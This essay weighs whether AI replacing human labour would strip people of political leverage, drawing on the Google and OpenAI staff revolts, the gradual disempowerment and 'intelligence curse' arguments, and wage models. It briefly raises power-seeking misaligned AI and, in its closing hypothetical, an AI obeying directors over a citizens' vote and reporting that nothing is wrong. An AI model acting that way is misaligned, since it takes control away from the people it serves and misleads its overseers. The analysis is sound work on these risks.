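Oil states are an imperfect test of what happens to people's political influence when a state no longer needs workers, because they still need soldiers, officials, doctors and builders. In the Gulf, many of those workers are foreigners who can be sent home, so a state can need workers as a group without needing any one of them enough to give them a vote. Qatar, for example, depends heavily on labour, yet foreign workers, who make up most of its population, have almost no political influence.

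### Google and OpenAI staff

Employees can sometimes influence public decisions through their employers. In 2017 Google began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and publicly promised not to design AI for weapons.

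The signers were only about 5 per cent of Google's staff, but AI specialists were scarce and other companies wanted them. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, while losing a hundred specialists would have cost Google $50 million if each cost $500,000 to replace. Bad publicity probably mattered too. The Pentagon found other companies to do the work.

Google responded differently in 2024, when employees occupied offices to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Google had cut 12,000 jobs the year before, and many technology workers were looking for work. But the contract was also much larger, worth $1.2 billion and shared with Amazon, and an occupation gives an employer an easier reason to dismiss people than a letter does. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.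 The staff of 2018 had changed one decision without gaining a lasting say, much like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model who get money but not the vote.

OpenAI's staff showed their leverage in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

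The staff had an excellent fallback because Microsoft had said it would hire all of them. The board had almost none, since a company that lost nine tenths of its researchers and engineers could hardly have kept developing its models. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The staff helped defeat the board of a non-profit whose duty was to humanity rather than to staff or investors, so the result was not obviously a gain for the public.

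The threat depended on the staff being hard to replace all at once. If only 70 people had signed, the board could have hired replacements. If other companies had been cutting research jobs, fewer people would have dared to sign. And if AI agents, which now do part of the research work at leading companies, had been able to keep the models running and improving, the board could have let all 700 leave.

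## Whether human influence would fall if AI replaced most cognitive work

In 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because nobody else could do their work. If AI could do most cognitive work in every sector, few people could make such a threat against an employer or a government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call the possible result gradual disempowerment. They argue that many small improvements in AI could cause people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

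*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about incentives. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in people for the same reason. They worry mostly about a small group of people who control AI, while Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole could lose control.

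Both arguments depend on four claims: that institutions serve people partly because they need them; that AI can remove that need; that votes, property and spending power would not then protect people; and that competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI anyway.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

People have indirect influence over institutions that need their work, because those institutions have reason to treat them well. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings gains from educating them, and an army that depends on volunteers has to offer them tolerable terms even if no law requires it. Drago and Laine write that Silicon Valley companies give programmers free meals and do their laundry because programmers are hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this influence from deliberate control through voting and consumer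 choice.

But needing people can also be a reason to coerce them. Slave owners needed their slaves' work and got it by force. And governments look after people whose work they don't need, such as those with severe disabilities. Oil states depend little on their citizens' taxes, but some have treated their citizens much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, but by 2010 child mortality was 9 per thousand births in Oman, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was 109.

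A defender can reply that being needed is only one of several influences on how people are treated. Workers have leverage only if someone needs them, though force can stop them from using it. A society can also afford to care for the minority who can't work when most people do, and this care is popular when workers expect to grow old themselves. Drago and Laine accept that moral change and growing wealth also made states more humane, and they expect AI to add to the wealth. The claim is plausible in this weaker form, but nobody has measured how much of people's good treatment depends on being needed.

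### Whether AI can remove the need

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. A company first stops hiring beginners, which is easier than dismissing people. As AI improves, the company needs fewer junior staff, then fewer managers, until only the top executives are left. Finally, the board might replace the executives too, though Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative. They expect regulation, unions and the value clients place on prestige to slow this in some industries.

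A task that can be automated may not be worth automating. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also point out that people watch sport partly because the athletes are human, so a machine that ran faster would not replace them.

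The cost objection is weaker for office work, where a company can rent one general-purpose AI system for many tasks instead of building a system for each. On the point about human company, Drago and Laine reply that a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents always want human teachers. People's preference for human work creates jobs only if they can pay for it.

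AI could remove most of the need for cognitive workers, but governments would still depend on people for physical work until robots could do that too.

### Whether votes and property would be enough

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, gives the optimists' answer that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains, especially to those who lose their jobs. Adults in a democracy can vote whether or not they work, and no advance in AI changes that by itself.

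Laws take effect only because many people carry them out. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials, police officers and soldiers to go along, and any of them might refuse. Drago and Laine point out that a ruler with an army of AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. Property rights have the same weakness, since a shareholder depends on courts and police to enforce a claim against a company.

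Companies need customers, but most customers get their money from wages, so losing jobs to AI would also reduce people's spending power. Drago and Laine think the economy could come to serve the goals of governments and wealthy owners, such as controlling territory or settling Mars, instead of meeting consumer demand. Companies would then sell energy, land, chips and robots to each other and to the state.

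This explains how votes and property could fail, but it doesn't show that they would. A legislature could forbid the government to replace soldiers and election officials with AI while there were still people in those jobs to enforce the ban. Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign that anyone could check, which is a rise in the share of a country's revenue that comes from taxes on companies. That share averaged 11.5 per cent across OECD countries in 2022. If it rose towards the roughly 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil, governments would be depending less on taxing people's work.

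### Whether competition would prevent restraint

People who see the danger may still be unable to avoid it alone. A company that keeps its staff could lose business to one that has replaced them. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxes AI to support its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose one country invests so much in data centres that its economy grows by 15 per cent a year, while another spends more on its people and grows by 10 per cent. If the two economies start equal, the first will be about 2.4 times as large as the second after 20 years.

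But a country can fall behind and still govern itself. Small, rich countries survive beside much larger ones, and France spends about 30 per cent of its national income on public social programmes. Governments have also agreed to give up dangerous technologies. Most signed a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Competition puts countries that show restraint at a disadvantage and makes agreements hard to enforce, but this evidence doesn't support the claim that it makes restraint impossible.

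Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, people lose their jobs and their influence without organised opposition that could change the outcome. Jedlička expects political movements and conflict to slow the process, reverse it or send different countries in different directions. People who expect AI to replace them may also act before it does.

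Opposition to AI is a good reason to doubt any forecast that human influence will decline smoothly. It offers less reassurance about the outcome, since opponents of a technology can lose, as the handloom weavers did. Opposition is also most likely to succeed while people still have work to withhold.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these scenarios still rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people didn't intend. Its author finds them much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. The argument is stronger against the claim that humanity would lose control than against the claim that most people would lose influence. If AI always obeys its owners, they keep their power, but it can still help a company dismiss its staff or a government watch its opponents.

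Some loss of influence would also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. Relying on AI does not by itself meet this standard, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change them. A country that lets AI run its tax office can reverse that choice if it keeps some people who know how to collect taxes.

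### The wage when both fallbacks change

In the wage example, AI can improve the employer's fallback and worsen the worker's at the same time. The job still produces 100 a day, and the two sides still split the surplus equally.

| Case | Employer's fallback | Worker's fallback | Surplus | Wage | Employer's loss if the worker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 25 |
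| AI does part of the work everywhere | 40 | 15 | 45 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| AI does the whole job for 15 a day | 85 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

When AI does part of the work everywhere, the wage falls by more than two fifths, to 37.5. The employer would still lose 22.5 a day if the worker refused to work, almost as much as in the base case. These workers are poorer but still have bargaining power. Once AI can do the whole job for 15, the employer keeps 85 with or without the worker, so it loses nothing if the worker refuses to work.

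The example holds output at 100, but AI could also make people more productive. If a person working with AI produced 150 and the employer still netted 85 from using AI alone, the surplus would be 50 and the wage 40. The surplus disappears only if employing a person adds no more than that person could get elsewhere.

The example also treats the worker's fallback of 15 as fixed. If the fallback comes from another job, it could fall further as AI gets cheaper. If it is a public benefit, politicians set the amount, and the worker's influence over them matters more than the wage bargain. The example also covers only one worker. An employer that can replace one person with AI might not find enough computing power to replace a thousand on the same day, so a strike could still hurt it.

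### How this differs from earlier automation

Earlier machines usually transformed one trade, or a few, at a time. Displaced workers could look for jobs elsewhere, although the handloom weavers found too few. If AI replaced most cognitive work across the economy, most of those alternatives would disappear at once, which would weaken workers' bargaining power. But it would also give lawyers, journalists, programmers and civil servants the same complaint at the same time. They are used to arguing in public, know people in government and, unlike the weavers, can vote, so political opposition might be stronger, at least at first.

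If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, new industries may hardly need to hire anyone, unlike those that followed earlier waves of automation. This would weaken workers, but it isn't certain to happen. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that Kulveit and colleagues took their chart of wages collapsing as a share of income from the scenario in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that limits how complex tasks can be. Without that limit, people keep their share of income, at least initially.

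AI may also be able to do the work of managers and founders. The owner of a cotton mill could dismiss spinners and still be needed to run the mill, but a company run by AI may not need a person in that role. Drago and Laine suggest that investment funds could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding people to lead them. Managers who expect to lose their own jobs have a reason to side with their staff. If they are replaced anyway, the company loses people who might have bent a rule for a worker, and power shifts further towards its owners.

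People brought in to break a strike can change sides. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers ordered to suppress strikers joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. AI systems have no relatives in the crowd and no wages of their own to defend. Developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, but anyone who controls the training could remove that refusal. Replacing people with AI systems therefore weakens both strikers and protesters. Their best remaining hope might be to win over the technicians who keep the data centres running.

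### Higher wages with a smaller share

People could lose leverage and still earn more. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who has advised Anthropic on economics, models an economy in which AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. In the model, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. It may leave people some work that the economy can grow without, perhaps in the arts or hospitality.

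Compute is still scarce in this economy, so a worker is worth what it would cost AI to do the same job. In the simplest version, where growth depends on every kind of work, two lines describe the result:

wage = output per unit of compute × compute needed to do the worker's job

total output = output per unit of compute × (compute available + compute needed to do everyone's job)

Suppose 100 workers each earned 65 before AI. Each unit of compute produces output worth 1, and replicating one worker takes 80 units.

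| | Early in the AI economy | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Units of compute | 8,000 | 792,000 |
| Total output | 16,000 | 800,000 |
| Wage per worker | 80 | 80 |
| Labour share | 50% | 1% |
| Output lost if half the workers stop | 25% | 0.5% |

Each worker earns more than before AI, but the wage stops rising while the economy grows fifty times larger. A strike by half the workers would be a disaster early on but hardly noticeable later. Restrepo, whose title refers to this change, writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AI economy "we would not be missed".

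Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. The proof uses an imaginary zone without AI. If total wages had fallen, a representative group of workers could move there, work as they used to and produce more than they now earn. In an efficient economy, someone would already have taken that opportunity. The proof covers only total wages, so some people could still lose. For example, someone's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last scarce task in their trade.

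The proof also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. People who wanted to work as before would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that doesn't help someone who owns no land. A worker's pay could also fall to 15 in this model, as in the bargaining example, because AI could do the job for 15. Restrepo's result rules out such a fall only for workers as a whole, as long as nothing else is scarce.

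Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers would gain, because Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, and a move from today's partial automation might turn out worse. They also warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to keep workers from earning what their work adds. Matthew Barnett, a researcher whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to live on before 2045. He gives economic reasons for this guess, such as competition for land.

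AI could also raise wages by making people's work more valuable. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that it does so in a model of an ageing economy, unless AI can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from technology that left plenty of work for people, so they are a poor guide to an economy where AI does most cognitive work.

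If wages did rise this way, people would have more money for lawyers, education and political campaigns, and perhaps more time for meetings. But influence often depends on having more money than the other side. If workers and owners of compute each spent 1 per cent of their income on politics, workers in the example would go from half of all political spending to a hundredth of it. Qatari citizens are among the richest people in the world and have little say over who governs them. However, they never had much political power, so their case can't show whether people who already had power would lose it as they got richer. On the whole, higher pay would do little to prevent a loss of influence, though it would make the loss more comfortable.

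### What people would still have

Pensioners have political influence without working. Since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid of losing their votes. But these governments depend on working taxpayers and officials, many of whom have retired parents and expect a pension themselves. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that an individual can have influence without working, but weaker evidence that a whole population could.

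It is easier for people to keep rights they already have than to win new ones. Courts, opposition parties and journalists can resist a government that tries to cancel an election, and most of them would already be in place before AI replaced many workers. Norway's democracy survived oil wealth partly because its rights and institutions were established before the oil money arrived.

Owning capital would help some people, but in the United States the richest tenth of households hold about nine tenths of the shares that households own. Most people would need far more capital to replace their wages with dividends, let alone to gain a say in how companies use AI.

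Physical and personal work would probably last longer than office work. Electricians who maintain the power grid could have considerable workplace power, because data centres need electricity. But displaced office workers would crowd into physical jobs, and AI could guide them through each step. Work that people value because a human does it may be safer from automation, but it gives workers less leverage, since a strike by footballers, for example, would disappoint millions of people but wouldn't stop the food supply.

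AI agents could help people bargain by reading contracts, comparing pay across thousands of workers or finding colleagues with the same complaint. If better organisation raised workers' share of the surplus from one half to seven tenths, the wage of 37.5 in the earlier example would rise to 46.5. But where AI can do the whole job for 15, the wage would be 15 however well workers negotiated. Employers would also have agents, and might afford better ones. Drago and Laine welcome AI that helps people cooperate on a large scale, but they doubt it will arrive before AI replaces much of human labour.

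### Replacing labour's leverage

Some proposals would give people money in place of wages. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on AI and taxes, proposes a "token tax", named after the small units of text that language models process. It argues that governments must pass such taxes while they still have a reason to look after citizens. The paper overstates its comparison with oil states by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. But its point about timing is good, because a majority of citizens can demand a tax more effectively while the government still needs their work.

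A tax on AI could also make the problem worse. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has a reason to please them, which is the incentive Drago and Laine fear. Sending the revenue straight to citizens would help them, but a later government could cut the payments. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns widely. Citizens would then have a claim on an asset instead of a payment that depends on the annual budget.

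To keep people useful, Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them, and to give ordinary people control of powerful AI that serves their own interests. They also want stronger democratic institutions and better defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise control. Competition could undermine these proposals, because a company will choose a person with AI over AI alone only if the person adds enough to cover the wage, and people may not always do so.

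A law could instead require that humans hold the jobs where refusal matters most, such as those of judges, election officials and some soldiers. They might work more slowly or less well than AI, but anyone who wanted to ignore a court ruling or an election result would still need many people's help. Such a law is the closest substitute for the leverage people get from their labour, because it keeps them in positions where they can refuse.

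### If citizens owned all the AI

In a hypothetical country, the ten million adults own all the AI in equal shares. AI does all the work, including policing and administration, and everyone receives a generous dividend. Nobody can strike, because nobody has a job, but the citizens still have leverage as owners. They can vote to dismiss the directors, change what the AI does or switch some of it off.

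Citizens would first have to keep their shares. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the most valuable industry, partly through later deals with the government. The imaginary country could avoid some of this by making the shares impossible to sell.

The citizens' control would then depend on whom the AI obeyed. Suppose they voted nine to one to dismiss the directors, and the directors told the AI to ignore the vote. Today, directors who tried this would need banks, staff and eventually the police to cooperate, but in the imaginary country they would need only the AI. If it obeyed the directors, the citizens would have no control, even though they owned everything. If it accepted only orders backed by a valid vote, the directors would be weaker than today's,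 because they would have no loyal staff to help them resist.

The citizens would also need some way to check that the AI had counted the votes correctly and was following their instructions. Few people would train for this work in a country without jobs, so the owners might have to pay several thousand people to study and test the AI, even if it could do that work better itself. The owners would then have someone else to ask when the directors and the AI both reported that nothing was wrong.
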